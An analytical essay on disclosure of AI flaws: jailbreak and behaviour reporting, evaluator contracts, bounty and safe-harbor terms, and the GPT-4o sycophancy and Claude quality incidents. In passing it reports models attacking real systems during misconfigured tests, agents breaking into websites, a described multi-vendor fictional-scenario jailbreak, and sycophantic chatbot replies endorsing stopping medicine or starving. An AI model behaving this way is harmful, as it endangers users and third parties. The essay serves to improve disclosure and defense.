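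Irregular eventually confirmed that all four announcements concerned the same issue. OpenAI attributed its part to a misunderstanding with Irregular. The test systems had live internet access, but the models had been told they were in a simulation. A model that attacks a target in a simulation is doing what the exercise calls for, and the mistake was connecting the exercise to real targets.

The separate announcements were misleading because readers could easily conclude that four models had independently escaped from four companies' control. Constantin argues that one faulty test setup is a problem of managing a supplier, whereas four independent failures would be evidence of what models can do. The companies that owned the systems were harmed either way, but the remedies differ. A developer worried about its model's behavior might retrain the model, while one worried about a supplier would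 check the supplier's network settings before the next test.

Each developer knew about its own model, but Irregular, as the common supplier, was best placed to see the pattern. Once it had told its clients, it could have published a short notice of the shared cause. Other customers whose models had not yet broken into anything would also have wanted to know about the open internet connection before scheduling a test.

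Coordinated disclosure in software usually handles this by having all affected suppliers agree on a date, but the slowest company can then hold up the rest. If the four developers had all waited for Google, the public would have learned nothing from any of them until September. The developers might also have disagreed about what had happened, since each had to check its own records.

A better arrangement would separate the facts the developers share from each developer's own details. Irregular could announce that several clients' models had reached live systems because of a configuration error, and each developer could then publish its findings when they were ready. Before any announcement, the coordinators would need to contact the companies whose systems the models had entered, so that those companies could look for stolen data.

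This depends on the evaluator being free to speak. Its contract may treat a client's test results as confidential, and naming four clients at once reveals something about each of them. Developers could agree in advance to let an evaluator tell other clients the cause of a testing failure, but not how any one model performed.

### When an app's flaw belongs to the model

Many people use AI models through products made by companies other than the developer. Suppose a pharmacy chain offers a chatbot built on a model it rents from a developer, and the chatbot encourages a customer to stop taking a prescribed medicine. The customer complains to the pharmacy. The fault might lie in the pharmacy's instructions to the model or in the model itself.

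The company that receives the report then has to pass it to the supplier that can fix the problem. The pharmacy first has to work out whether the supplier is responsible, which it could do by asking 1,000 realistic medical questions under three sets of conditions. The results in the table are invented to show what each of the two explanations would look like.

| Conditions | Harmful answers if the model is at fault | Harmful answers if the app's instructions are at fault |
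|---|---|---|
| The pharmacy's chatbot as customers see it | 12 | 12 |
| The same model without the pharmacy's instructions | 11 | 0 |
| The pharmacy's instructions with another developer's model | 1 | 13 |

In the second column, the harmful answers occur with one model whatever the instructions, so the pharmacy should send its results to the developer. In the last column, they occur with one set of instructions whatever the model, and the pharmacy can rewrite those itself. Real results could be less clear. A model might give harmful answers only when a company tells it to be warm and supportive, and then each side could reasonably ask the other to change something. The pharmacy should rewrite its instructions at once in any case, because that takes an afternoon and retraining a model takes much longer.

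A report that passes from a customer to a pharmacy to a model developer can lose information at every step. The customer may not know that a model developer is involved. The pharmacy's support staff may not record the model's version, and the pharmacy may have no right to forward a conversation that includes a customer's medical history. The pharmacy can send the developer its own test conversations instead, if they show the same behavior. A large pharmacy chain probably has an account manager at the developer who can find the right team, while a two-person startup may have to use the general support form.

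An AI developer can also send warnings to the app. OpenAI runs a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions in situations such as transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes, and can stop the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a flag doesn't establish that the agent disobeyed its instructions, and the system can miss problems. OpenAI tells app developers to keep their own safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions.

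Such flags could help the owner of the damaged website. If the owner reported that pages had disappeared between 2:00 and 2:10 p.m., the firm that built the agent could look for a flag about destructive changes at that time. A match would connect the report to a particular conversation, which the owner could not do from server logs alone. The owner would still need to identify the firm, so the flags are most useful when the agent also leaves a label on the sites it visits.

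AI developers also have to report flaws to other companies. In July, OpenAI notified JFrog, which makes a software tool OpenAI used, about a vulnerability that OpenAI's agents had exploited. OpenAI's policy is to send such reports to a supplier's product security team, a coordinating body such as CERT/CC or a private channel on GitHub. Staff generally avoid public bug trackers and bounty programs. A member of OpenAI's disclosure team also checks whether OpenAI itself uses the affected product.

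This procedure is sensible and gives the task to a definite group, but it covers flaws in other companies' software. The operator of DSEWiki needed a different kind of message, one from somebody at OpenAI saying that the company's agents had been writing on the site. The same disclosure team could plausibly send it, since its members already know how to find a contact at another organization and agree on what to publish.

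### A coordinator for several developers

A researcher whose stage-play jailbreak works on five companies' models could report it to each company separately, but would have to follow five sets of rules, and some of the companies would probably reject the report as out of scope. A coordinator can contact all five and give each the same evidence.

CERT/CC did this in April 2025, when it published a vulnerability note about two jailbreaks that worked on chatbots from several companies, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. One used a fictional scenario, much like the stage play. CERT/CC listed the affected services together and reported that suppliers had provided statements and changed their services.

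The case shows that an existing software institution can handle a jailbreak, even one that doesn't qualify for a CVE number. It is weaker evidence that the suppliers solved the problem, because a coordinator can't easily check whether other wordings still work on each model. CERT/CC's contacts are also probably security teams, since it normally deals with them. If a security team excludes jailbreaks from its scope, the report may not reach the people who can change the model.

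Longpre and colleagues want a dedicated coordination center for AI flaws. Someone who found a flaw would send one report to the center, which would pass it to the developers, app makers and others the flaw might affect. The center could also notice when separate reports describe the same problem, as someone should have done with the four announcements about Irregular's tests.

The proposal would be especially useful to people who can't identify the developer. DSEWiki's moderator could have sent the center a few posts with their timestamps, and the center could have asked each large developer to check whether its agents had visited the site. This would work only if the developers answered promptly and honestly, so membership would have to require them to search their records and reply by a deadline.

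An obvious danger is that the center would collect working methods for getting dangerous information out of many models. Sharing them widely adds to the risk. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking a report, and the chances are independent, sending it to four developers gives about a 4% chance of a leak. Sending it to 50 companies raises that to about 39%:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39.

The center could reduce the risk by sending the full method only to companies whose models are vulnerable to it. But someone has to test the models to identify those companies, and the center might need skilled staff and access to dozens of products to do so. It could instead send every company a short description and let those that want to run their own tests request the details under stricter conditions. App makers would often need only the description, since they can't retrain the model.

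Another objection is the workload. Bounty programs already receive more AI-written reports than they can comfortably handle, and a center that accepted reports about every developer would attract even more. If it forwarded them all, 1,000 worthless reports sent to five companies would become 5,000 to reject, so the center would have to do some triage itself. Its analysts could make the same mistakes as a company's, but one wrong rejection would keep the report from every developer.

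Companies might also leave a shared problem to one another, because it is less clear whom to blame for an unfixed flaw than when only one developer is responsible for it. If a center sends the same report to ten developers, each may wait to see whether the others consider it serious. The center could counter this by publishing which companies had replied and what they had done, much as CERT/CC publishes suppliers' statements.

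Extending CERT/CC would probably be cheaper than creating a new institution, since it already has contacts, procedures and experience with reports that affect many suppliers. CERT/CC would need specialists who can judge model behavior and a contact on each developer's safety team as well as its security team. A new center would make more sense if most reports concerned sycophancy or stray agents, because a security coordinator's existing contacts would be less useful for those.

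## Publication deadlines, legal protection and payment for reporters

People who find a flaw may tell the company, publish what they know or keep quiet, and how the company takes reports affects which they choose. A researcher who could earn a $20,000 bounty has much more reason to wait for the company's permission to publish than someone who emailed an address that offers no payment and got no reply.

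### Why software researchers set deadlines

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, gives developers 90 days to fix what it finds. If a developer releases a fix in that time, the team publishes the technical details 30 days later, so users have a chance to install it. Otherwise it publishes on day 90, though a developer who commits to releasing a fix within the following two weeks can get an extension. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the developer gets seven days. The team last updated these rules in July 2025 (Google Project Zero, 2019). New Zealand's electronic intelligence agency also says that many companies and government agencies use a 90-day period (GCSB, 2025).

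Telling the developer first protects users, because attackers don't learn about the flaw from the researcher before a fix exists. The publication deadline pressures the developer to fix it. For more than a decade, Google's researchers had let developers choose the publication date, and many fixes took over six months, while some never came. Delay is dangerous because attackers regularly find the same flaws on their own.

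Developers usually meet the deadline set by Google's Project Zero. Of the 1,927 flaws the team counted from February 2015 to July 2025, developers fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during the two-week extension. The team published the other 60, about 3%, without a patch. These figures don't show how fast the same developers would have worked without a deadline. Project Zero understands that some companies have put its reports ahead of those with no deadline, so some of these fixes may have delayed work on other people's reports. An unknown researcher who sets the same deadline may not get the same attention as Google.

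In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero also publishes a short notice within about a week of each report, listing the company, the product and the date the deadline expires. Attackers learn almost nothing from the notice, since any complex program has flaws, but everyone can see how long the developer has known about the flaw.

### When no patch is coming

Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed flaw rarely helps attackers. Publication usually reveals only one of the several flaws an attack needs, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could probably have managed without it.

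That argument doesn't work for a jailbreak, which is often a finished attack. If a researcher publishes the stage-play wording that gets nerve-agent instructions out of a model, anyone can immediately paste it into a chat. Waiting 90 days only postpones the problem if the developer can't fix it. The researcher could instead publish that the jailbreak exists and how often it works, but keep the wording private. AIM-Nelson did something similar after waiting 94 days for Anthropic, but readers couldn't check the claim.

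With sycophancy, however, delaying publication can hurt users. The chatbot that encourages people to stop taking prescribed medicine harms them without an attacker's help, so secrecy doesn't protect them. If it gives 10,000 such answers a day, as in the invented triage example, it will give 900,000 during a 90-day wait. Users who knew about the problem could ask a pharmacist. Some notice is still useful, because the developer can point out mistakes in the research and might be able to add a filter quickly, but a week or two would probably be enough.

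A company may also decide that a report doesn't describe a vulnerability. When a developer tells Project Zero that it won't issue a patch, the team publishes the details and treats the flaw as an ordinary bug. The team says this has led developers to triage its reports more carefully. Anthropic's reversal after Rehberger published a report it had closed is consistent with that. The practice is fair to the company, which has little reason to demand secrecy about something it considers harmless. Publication is riskier when a company rejects a dangerous jailbreak only because its program doesn't cover jailbreaks, since any harm would fall on the public.

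### Transluce's two sets of rules

Transluce, a nonprofit lab that evaluates AI systems, has written a policy that deals with this difference directly. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 27, 2026, separates security vulnerabilities from behavioral flaws. To count as a security vulnerability, a problem must be reproducible and pass a three-part test:

- it is clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable
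- malicious actors could exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and it would give them meaningful help
- a specific technical fix exists and is feasible

If Transluce found that a hidden instruction could make an assistant send a private file to a stranger, it would normally tell the developer before publishing. If the system is publicly available, Transluce generally won't delay publication for more than 60 days after notifying the developer. The two can agree on a longer period if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem.

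The third condition makes sense because a developer that can't fix a flaw has little use for advance notice. But Transluce also counts a few severe safeguard failures as security vulnerabilities, including universal jailbreaks and those related to biological or offensive cyber capabilities. These may not have a specific fix, since blocking one technique may leave others that work. Transluce seems to have put them in the stricter category mainly because of the damage they could do.

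Sycophancy, deception, manipulation, hate speech and most other problems with model behavior fall under the second heading. For these, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. It considers whether a specific fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it within a reasonable period, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. Publication may be better if it would help people choose a safer product without helping attackers much. By these criteria, Transluce could reasonably publish a study of the chatbot's medical advice without notifying the developer first.

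The policy has five exceptions:

- **Dangerous information.** Transluce may withhold details that would do more harm than good, especially when nobody can patch the system. Models whose weights are public are an obvious example, because the developer can't recall the copies.
- **Future testing.** It may keep some attack wordings secret so that it can later check whether a developer has fixed the general problem or only blocked the published examples.
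- **Uncooperative developers.** It may give no notice to a company that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with safe harbor, or that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers.
- **Contracts.** A nondisclosure agreement may prevent it from following the policy.
- **Privacy.** It may remove sensitive personal information.

Transluce also differs from Project Zero in that it may warn other developers about a security vulnerability that could affect their systems. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties, because it has found that sharing under embargo increases leaks and slows patches. Both positions are defensible, because one company can usually fix a software flaw for everyone who uses the product, while each AI developer has to defend its own model against a shared jailbreak.

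Transluce's approach to behavioral flaws is more sensible than a fixed deadline, but it gives developers little certainty. It also depends heavily on the evaluator's judgment, and an evaluator that hopes to work with a company again has a reason to be generous to it.

### The AEF-1 standard

Transluce wrote its policy partly to meet AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations of AI systems. According to Transluce, requirement 5.4 of AEF-1 obliges evaluators to publish and follow a disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they find. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, released the standard on December 4, 2025. On its *Governance* page, Transluce says that it founded and chairs the forum.

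AEF-1 also covers the evaluator's relationship with the company, but critics think that part is weak. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the standard's checklist has a question about whether evaluation staff work for the company or its direct competitors at the time of the evaluation, but none about jobs they have just left or are about to take. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, answered "No" to the question in an assessment of Anthropic although one of its evaluators was discussing a job there. METR doesn't seem to have hidden the talks, since Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures, but the checklist didn't prompt it to reveal them. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

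Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't address a company's power to grant or refuse future access. This objection matters most for publication, because an evaluator with full editorial control can still soften a report to be invited back. A stricter checklist would expose job offers fairly well but couldn't do much about this pressure. Longer contracts that a company can't easily end might help more.

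### What reporters agree to

Anthropic's public bounty rules support researchers' right to publish but let Anthropic control the timing. Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal a vulnerability, or even that it exists, until they have its written confirmation. It sets no deadline for giving that confirmation. Without it, a researcher who followed these rules couldn't publish the kind of notice that Project Zero is testing, let alone the full details on day 90.

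Anthropic also promises never to restrict researchers from reporting similar vulnerabilities to other companies. This is valuable when a flaw affects several developers, although the researcher would have to avoid revealing anything about Anthropic's own systems.

Private programs can be stricter. Piao and colleagues found ten AI vendors that run programs whose scope only invited researchers can see. Their study doesn't cover those programs' confidentiality terms, but OpenAI's biology bounties have strict nondisclosure agreements. Secrecy makes sense for weapons information, but it also means the public may never learn how many people broke the safeguards or how long OpenAI took to repair them.

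Policies often don't mention publication. Piao and colleagues found disclosure guidelines in 56% of the policies that mention AI and 50% of the others. Without guidelines, a researcher has to guess how long to wait before publishing. It helps if the company has said when it will reply, because the researcher can then treat silence after that date as a refusal. About 65% of the policies that mention AI make some commitment about reply times, compared with 31% of the rest.

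### Embedded evaluators

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators can see far more than participants in a bounty program can, but they need the company's agreement to get in, which limits what they can publish.

On September 18, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations set out the terms they considered acceptable in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted companies to limit nondisclosure agreements and allow the release of findings after a time-limited redaction process. Companies could redact findings only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. The signatories also wanted protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

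A few days later, OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors, which include giving the company time to fix the problems they find before they publish (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Transluce, METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organizations publish their own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

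The table compares these terms with those for other reporters.

| Reporter | Control over publication | Company's power to delay or redact |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | Publishes on its own schedule | None, apart from a possible two-week extension |
| Researcher in Anthropic's public bounty | Needs written confirmation | Delay with no fixed limit |
| Participant in OpenAI's earlier biology bounties | Bound by a nondisclosure agreement | Covers all prompts, answers and findings |
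| METR at Anthropic | Writes its own reports | Narrow redactions, but no veto |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Writes its own report | Redactions, and no publication about internal-only models |

The entry for METR comes from Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

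Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI sees the report before release and can ask for the removal of intellectual property "and other non-public information". These grounds are much broader than the list of critical interests in the September letter, which Transluce's chief executive had signed in a personal capacity eight weeks before the announcement. Transluce doesn't mention a time limit on redactions.

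Some other terms make up for this. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. It can say publicly if the restrictions affected its conclusions, and it will report what access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full, unredacted findings, so it could notice if OpenAI removed something important, though it would still have to decide to act.

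The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to judge. The public can't use those models, so it may not need a warning, and describing them could reveal trade secrets. But OpenAI's agents used DSEWiki and broke into Hugging Face, and neither required the models to be publicly released. If Transluce found a similar danger in an internal model, it could tell the committee but not the people who run the websites at risk.

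Apollo Research, a safety lab, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of Apollo's work an essential part of the agreement. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and might have left it unable to reach a definite finding. If an evaluator isn't allowed to discuss such limits, readers could mistake an inconclusive report for reassurance.

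NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts the pilot with a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give outsiders "employee level" access. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the partners credible and welcomes the program, but thinks it falls short of the promise. The gap affects publication as well as access, because generous publishing rights are of little use to an evaluator who hasn't seen the important evidence.

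### What safe harbor covers

Piao and colleagues found a safe harbor clause in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of those that don't. In total, roughly 54 of the 264 vendors, or about one in five, have such a clause. Companies with more complete policies are more likely both to mention AI and to offer safe harbor, so the difference between the groups doesn't show that companies are especially protective of AI research.

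A policy that mentions AI doesn't necessarily give legal protection to people who study harmful model behavior. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith efforts to "research and disclose vulnerabilities" under its bounty rules. Those rules exclude jailbreaks and harmful content, so researchers who report such problems can't be sure that the promise applies, although Anthropic would gain little from suing them.

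Even a security researcher has to trust the company's judgment, because Anthropic reserves the "sole determination" of whether someone acted in good faith. It also requires reports to be unconditional and free of threats, so a researcher who announced a 90-day publication deadline might wonder whether that counts as a condition. It probably doesn't, but Anthropic could easily remove the doubt by naming an acceptable deadline.

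Terms of service create another risk. Longpre and Appel warn that bans on "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection" can deter research if companies read them broadly. The best research on rare behavior is especially at risk, because someone who sends a chatbot 30,000 medical questions to measure how often it gives a dangerous answer may look much like someone copying the model's answers to train a competitor.

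The company can also suspend the researcher's account. Anthropic's safe harbor covers legal action and doesn't mention accounts. A suspension takes the company almost no effort, but it can end a study and cut the researcher off from evidence in old conversations. The company may also suspend an account by mistake, because someone testing whether a model gives weapon instructions has to send the same requests as someone who wants the instructions.

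Anthropic already partly solves this problem in its security bounty. Researchers must register accounts with a HackerOne email address and attach their HackerOne username to each request, so staff can tell their traffic from an attacker's. A company could offer safety researchers the same arrangement and promise not to suspend a registered account without asking its owner first. But the company might treat registered accounts differently, which would make the results less representative of what ordinary users experience. Researchers could check for this by repeating a small, harmless part of the study from an unregistered account.

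Longpre and Appel propose a safe harbor in which companies commit to taking no legal action unless there is evidence that a researcher broke the published rules. This is more protective than Anthropic's clause, under which the company alone decides whether the researcher qualifies. They also want companies to cover safety flaws as well as security flaws, and to let people report anonymously and still discuss the repair. Anonymity would protect someone who feared losing an account, though a company might have trouble paying a person it couldn't identify.

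A company's promise binds only that company. A researcher who tests one jailbreak on models from five companies needs five promises, and even those don't prevent prosecution. HackerOne has therefore asked for changes in law and government policy. Cohen and Sherrets, in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, say the company has supported an exemption from copyright restrictions for good-faith AI research and urged the US Department of Justice to extend its protections for good-faith security research to AI research. HackerOne earns money from running disclosure programs and helped write the proposal by Longpre and colleagues, so its support isn't independent confirmation. The legal argument is still sound, because only public authorities can remove the risk of prosecution.

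### What companies pay

Only 33 of the programs that Piao and colleagues studied accept reports of AI flaws, pay for them and publish the rewards. Of these, 20 use the same reward scale for AI flaws and conventional ones. Nine pay more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, often because they class their AI products as core assets. The other four pay less, and the researchers suggest that they may think AI flaws have less impact or are easier to find. No program's top reward for an AI flaw exceeds its top reward for a conventional one.

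These prices suggest that companies don't undervalue the AI reports they accept. They don't show much about how companies value reports of sycophancy or dangerous advice, which usually earn nothing because they are out of scope.

A reward also gives the company influence over publication, because a researcher who breaks the rules may lose both the money and the safe harbor. The table shows how the incentives combine on each route, though most of its entries are inferences from the companies' rules.

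| Route | Reason to report privately | Reason to publish | Reason to stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public security bounty | Payment, credit and legal protection | The company rejects the report or delays | The report may be a duplicate and earn nothing |
| Private jailbreak bounty | A large reward | Very little, because of the nondisclosure agreement | The researcher didn't get into the program |
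| Unpaid mailbox for model behavior | A chance that the company fixes the problem before others copy it | No reply and no deadline | Unclear legal protection and a risk to the account |
| Feedback button or support | It is quick and may bring help | A public complaint may get more attention | Worries about privacy, or doubt that anyone will read it |
| Embedded evaluation | The contract requires it | The evaluator exists to inform the public | Redactions, or hope of future access |
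| No channel | None | It may be the only way to warn users | No legal protection |

The last row applies to the 96 vendors for which Piao and colleagues found no contact. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns in its *Vulnerability disclosure Toolkit v2* that if a company provides no route for reports, people who find vulnerabilities might publish them instead, which could damage the company's reputation and lead to an attack.

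Legal protection can matter as much as money. If a researcher has a 20% chance of earning $5,000 for a report and a 1% chance of facing a $100,000 legal bill, the expected reward and the expected cost are both $1,000. The company could make reporting worthwhile by doubling the reward, or it could remove the legal threat for almost nothing. People who can't afford a lawyer would probably prefer the legal protection.

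### Evidence from software

Research on ordinary software gives some support to both measures. In the studies that Piao and colleagues review, bug bounties led people to report more vulnerabilities and often cost less than internal security work. Bug hunters complained about slow responses, arguments over severity and a lack of feedback. Academic researchers who reported flaws met inconsistent procedures and sometimes hostility.

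Payment very likely increases the number of reports about AI as well, and the flood of AI-written submissions in 2026 suggests that it may attract too many. The cost advantage is less certain to carry over, because rare model behavior takes so much testing to confirm that bounties for it could be expensive even if the rewards were small.

The complaints about poor communication probably apply to AI companies with little change. Piao and colleagues describe an earlier case in which researchers told several companies that invisible characters could disrupt their commercial language systems. The researchers got little response, and most of the companies didn't fix the flaw at the time.

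The software findings are a poor guide to ordinary users, because they come from people who were looking for flaws and often hoped to be paid. A user whose chatbot praised them for giving up their medicine probably isn't thinking about a bounty or a lawsuit. A prompt reply from a person would do more than payment or legal protection to encourage that user to report the next problem.

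## What companies learn from the reports they receive

To learn from a report, a company has to connect it with similar ones, find the cause, write a test for the problem, change the model or the product around it, and tell the people who need to know. A prompt reply doesn't improve the model, though it may encourage people to report again.

### From one report to a changed model

Suppose 40 people press thumbs-down after a chatbot encourages them to stop taking prescribed medicine, three more email support, and a researcher writes to the mailbox for reports about model behavior. The person reading the mailbox sees one odd case, and the support team sees three. Finding all 44 requires searching the reports together, which is practical only if the teams share a record or at least use the same labels.

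If the complaints began in the week of an update, engineers can look for the cause by asking the old and new models the same questions. If the complaints go back a year, the behavior is probably older than any recent change and harder to trace.

The next step is to turn the complaint into a test. Anthropic says that teams without tests wait for complaints, reproduce each problem by hand, fix it and hope that nothing else has got worse. Anthropic first improved Claude Code using feedback from employees and users. It later added tests, starting with narrow areas such as concision and file edits.

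If the harmful answer is as rare as in the triage example, confirming a fix takes about 30,000 test conversations, as many as finding the problem did. Staff can use fewer by building the test from the conversations people reported. If questions like those produced the harmful answer once in 50 attempts before the fix, about 150 attempts are enough.

A company can deploy a filter or a new standing instruction within hours. Retraining takes longer but may also prevent harmful answers to wordings that nobody has reported. The company can then ask the reporter whether the problem is fixed, and publish what it found so that other developers can test their own models.

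This work tends to be interrupted at a different point in each intake route. Companies reveal little about how they handle reports internally, so these entries are inferences from their rules and published cases.

| Route | Step most likely to fail | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security bounty | Connecting similar reports | Staff close content reports as out of scope and may not count them |
| Private jailbreak bounty | Publishing | Nondisclosure agreements cover the findings |
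| Unpaid mailbox | Telling the reporter | Nobody has promised a reply |
| Feedback button | Finding the cause | A thumbs-down may not explain what was wrong |
| Customer support | Reaching the people who train the model | Agents answer the customer and close the case |
| Legal department | Sharing the cause inside the company | Lawyers may restrict the analysis to protect privilege |
| Affected organization | Identifying the model | The organization has its own logs but not the prompt |

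### Incidents that disclosure policies leave out

To see whether vendors accept reports of the problems that actually occur, Piao and colleagues compared vendors' policies with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases submitted by journalists, researchers and users. They took 1,130 incidents up to December 2024 and linked about 320 of them to 47 of the vendors in their sample. (The study gives the total as both 320 and 319.)

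Content safety problems made up 41% of the linked incidents (26% discrimination and toxic content, 15% misinformation), but only about 5% of vendors accept them as vulnerability reports. Model theft and adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model err) feature prominently in the policies of Amazon, Meta and Microsoft but made up less than 10% of incidents.

The 41% counts incidents and the 5% counts companies, so the gap is hard to interpret. The gap would matter less if the few vendors that accept content reports were responsible for most of the incidents. But OpenAI, which excludes content problems from its security bounty, accounted for about a fifth of all company mentions and 26% of those about misinformation.

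The database also depends heavily on news reports. Piao and colleagues warn that it may overrepresent misinformation, which is meant to attract attention and often interests political reporters. Security flaws may go unrecorded because a company fixed them quietly or nobody noticed the attack. If content incidents were twice as likely as others to enter the database, their true share would be about 26% instead of 41%, which is still large.

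News coverage could also make some content problems look rarer than they are. News outlets report on a false image of a politician, but they usually don't cover a case where someone quietly stops taking medicine after a private chat.

Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors track content safety problems through dedicated reporting channels and by monitoring use, and that they share enough data for outside researchers to study the harm. They don't conclude that bounties should cover these problems. Their recommendations are sensible, provided that someone at the company can act on the trends they find.

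### OpenAI and the sycophantic update

OpenAI had plenty of information about users' reactions before it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company misread it. The company had run an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's.

| Signal | Who had it | Why it didn't stop the release |
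|---|---|---|
| Tests on fixed sets of questions | Staff reviewing the update | Results were generally good, but no release test measured sycophancy |
| A/B test | Staff reviewing the update | The users who tried the model seemed to like it |
| Hands-on impressions | Expert testers | Some thought the model "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were subjective and mostly about tone |
| Research on emotional reliance | OpenAI researchers | The work was not yet part of the release process |

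Although the testers were uneasy about the update, OpenAI released it because users seemed to approve of it. The company later called this decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor check on this update because its measures included the same kind of user ratings that had helped train the model. A model that had learned to please people was likely to do well on the test.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. Staff monitored early use and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Users also complained publicly. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes an exchange, first reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations. ChatGPT replied, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger".

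OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It could act this quickly because the behavior had changed for everyone at once and an older version was available. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

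OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems such as deception and unreliability block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let some volunteers try updates early and to tell users more about each change.

These are good remedies for a bad update, but the problem existed before it. The mother in Utah complained to the FTC in March, and Allan Brooks's three weeks of delusion came in May, after OpenAI had restored the previous version. That version was less sycophantic, but users could still come to serious harm. Comparing each new model only with the last one would miss a fault that both share.

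### Anthropic and the degraded answers

Anthropic's users had good reason to complain in August 2025, but its staff had trouble distinguishing these complaints from the usual ones. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the problems to three bugs in the systems that run Claude. The bugs reduced the quality of Claude's responses rather than causing harmful behavior, but reports of either kind have to go through the same steps.

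The first bug began on August 5 and sent about 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong type of server. Two more appeared on August 25 and 26. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other could remove the most probable next word from Claude's options. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the first bug much worse. At its peak two days later, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

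The 0.8% figure greatly understates the effect on some users, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation were likely to go there too. Other users saw nothing wrong, so the reports seemed to contradict each other.

Overall feedback rates can hide such a bug. Suppose users press thumbs-down on 1% of normal answers and 5% of degraded ones. If 0.8% of answers are degraded, the overall thumbs-down rate rises from 1% to only 1.03%, too small a rise to notice. If 16% are degraded, it reaches 1.64%. But with enough ratings, staff who sorted the feedback by server type would see a rate of 5% on one type and 1% on the other from the first week.

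Anthropic knew that complaints were increasing online but had no clear way to link them to recent changes, so when complaints jumped on August 29, staff didn't immediately suspect the traffic change. The company had also relied too much on noisy tests. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said its tests "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

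Privacy rules also made the investigation harder by limiting engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users hadn't submitted as feedback. The rules protect people who tell Claude private things, but they also mean engineers may have nothing to examine when someone complains on social media. A thumbs-down is much more useful to them because it sends the conversation.

In *Model output quality* (2025), its public record of the incident, Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it identify and isolate the bugs. Reports about an older model, Opus 3, led Anthropic to undo a change on that model too. It also undid the change on Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it couldn't reproduce the bug there. An analyst who closed every report they couldn't reproduce would have left the change in place on Sonnet 4.

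Anthropic promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the systems customers use. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), it also planned better tools for investigating user feedback without sacrificing privacy.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces similar complaints from March and April 2026 to three changes in the product. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, another had a bug that kept erasing Claude's earlier reasoning, and the third added an instruction to write shorter answers. At first, the complaints again looked like normal variation, and neither the company's tests nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems. Many employees were using a different version from the public one.

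Anthropic said it was ultimately able to find and fix the faults in Claude Code because people had used the feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples. Stella Laurenzo, an outsider, analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had begun editing code before researching it properly. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the symptoms she described closely matched the causes Anthropic found. It also cites Fortune's finding that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's first response.

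Anthropic has since promised that more employees will use the public version and that it will test every change to Claude Code's standing instructions more broadly. The new faults suggest that tests written after one failure may not catch the next. They don't show that Anthropic ignored its earlier promises, because they differed from the earlier faults and were in a different part of the product.

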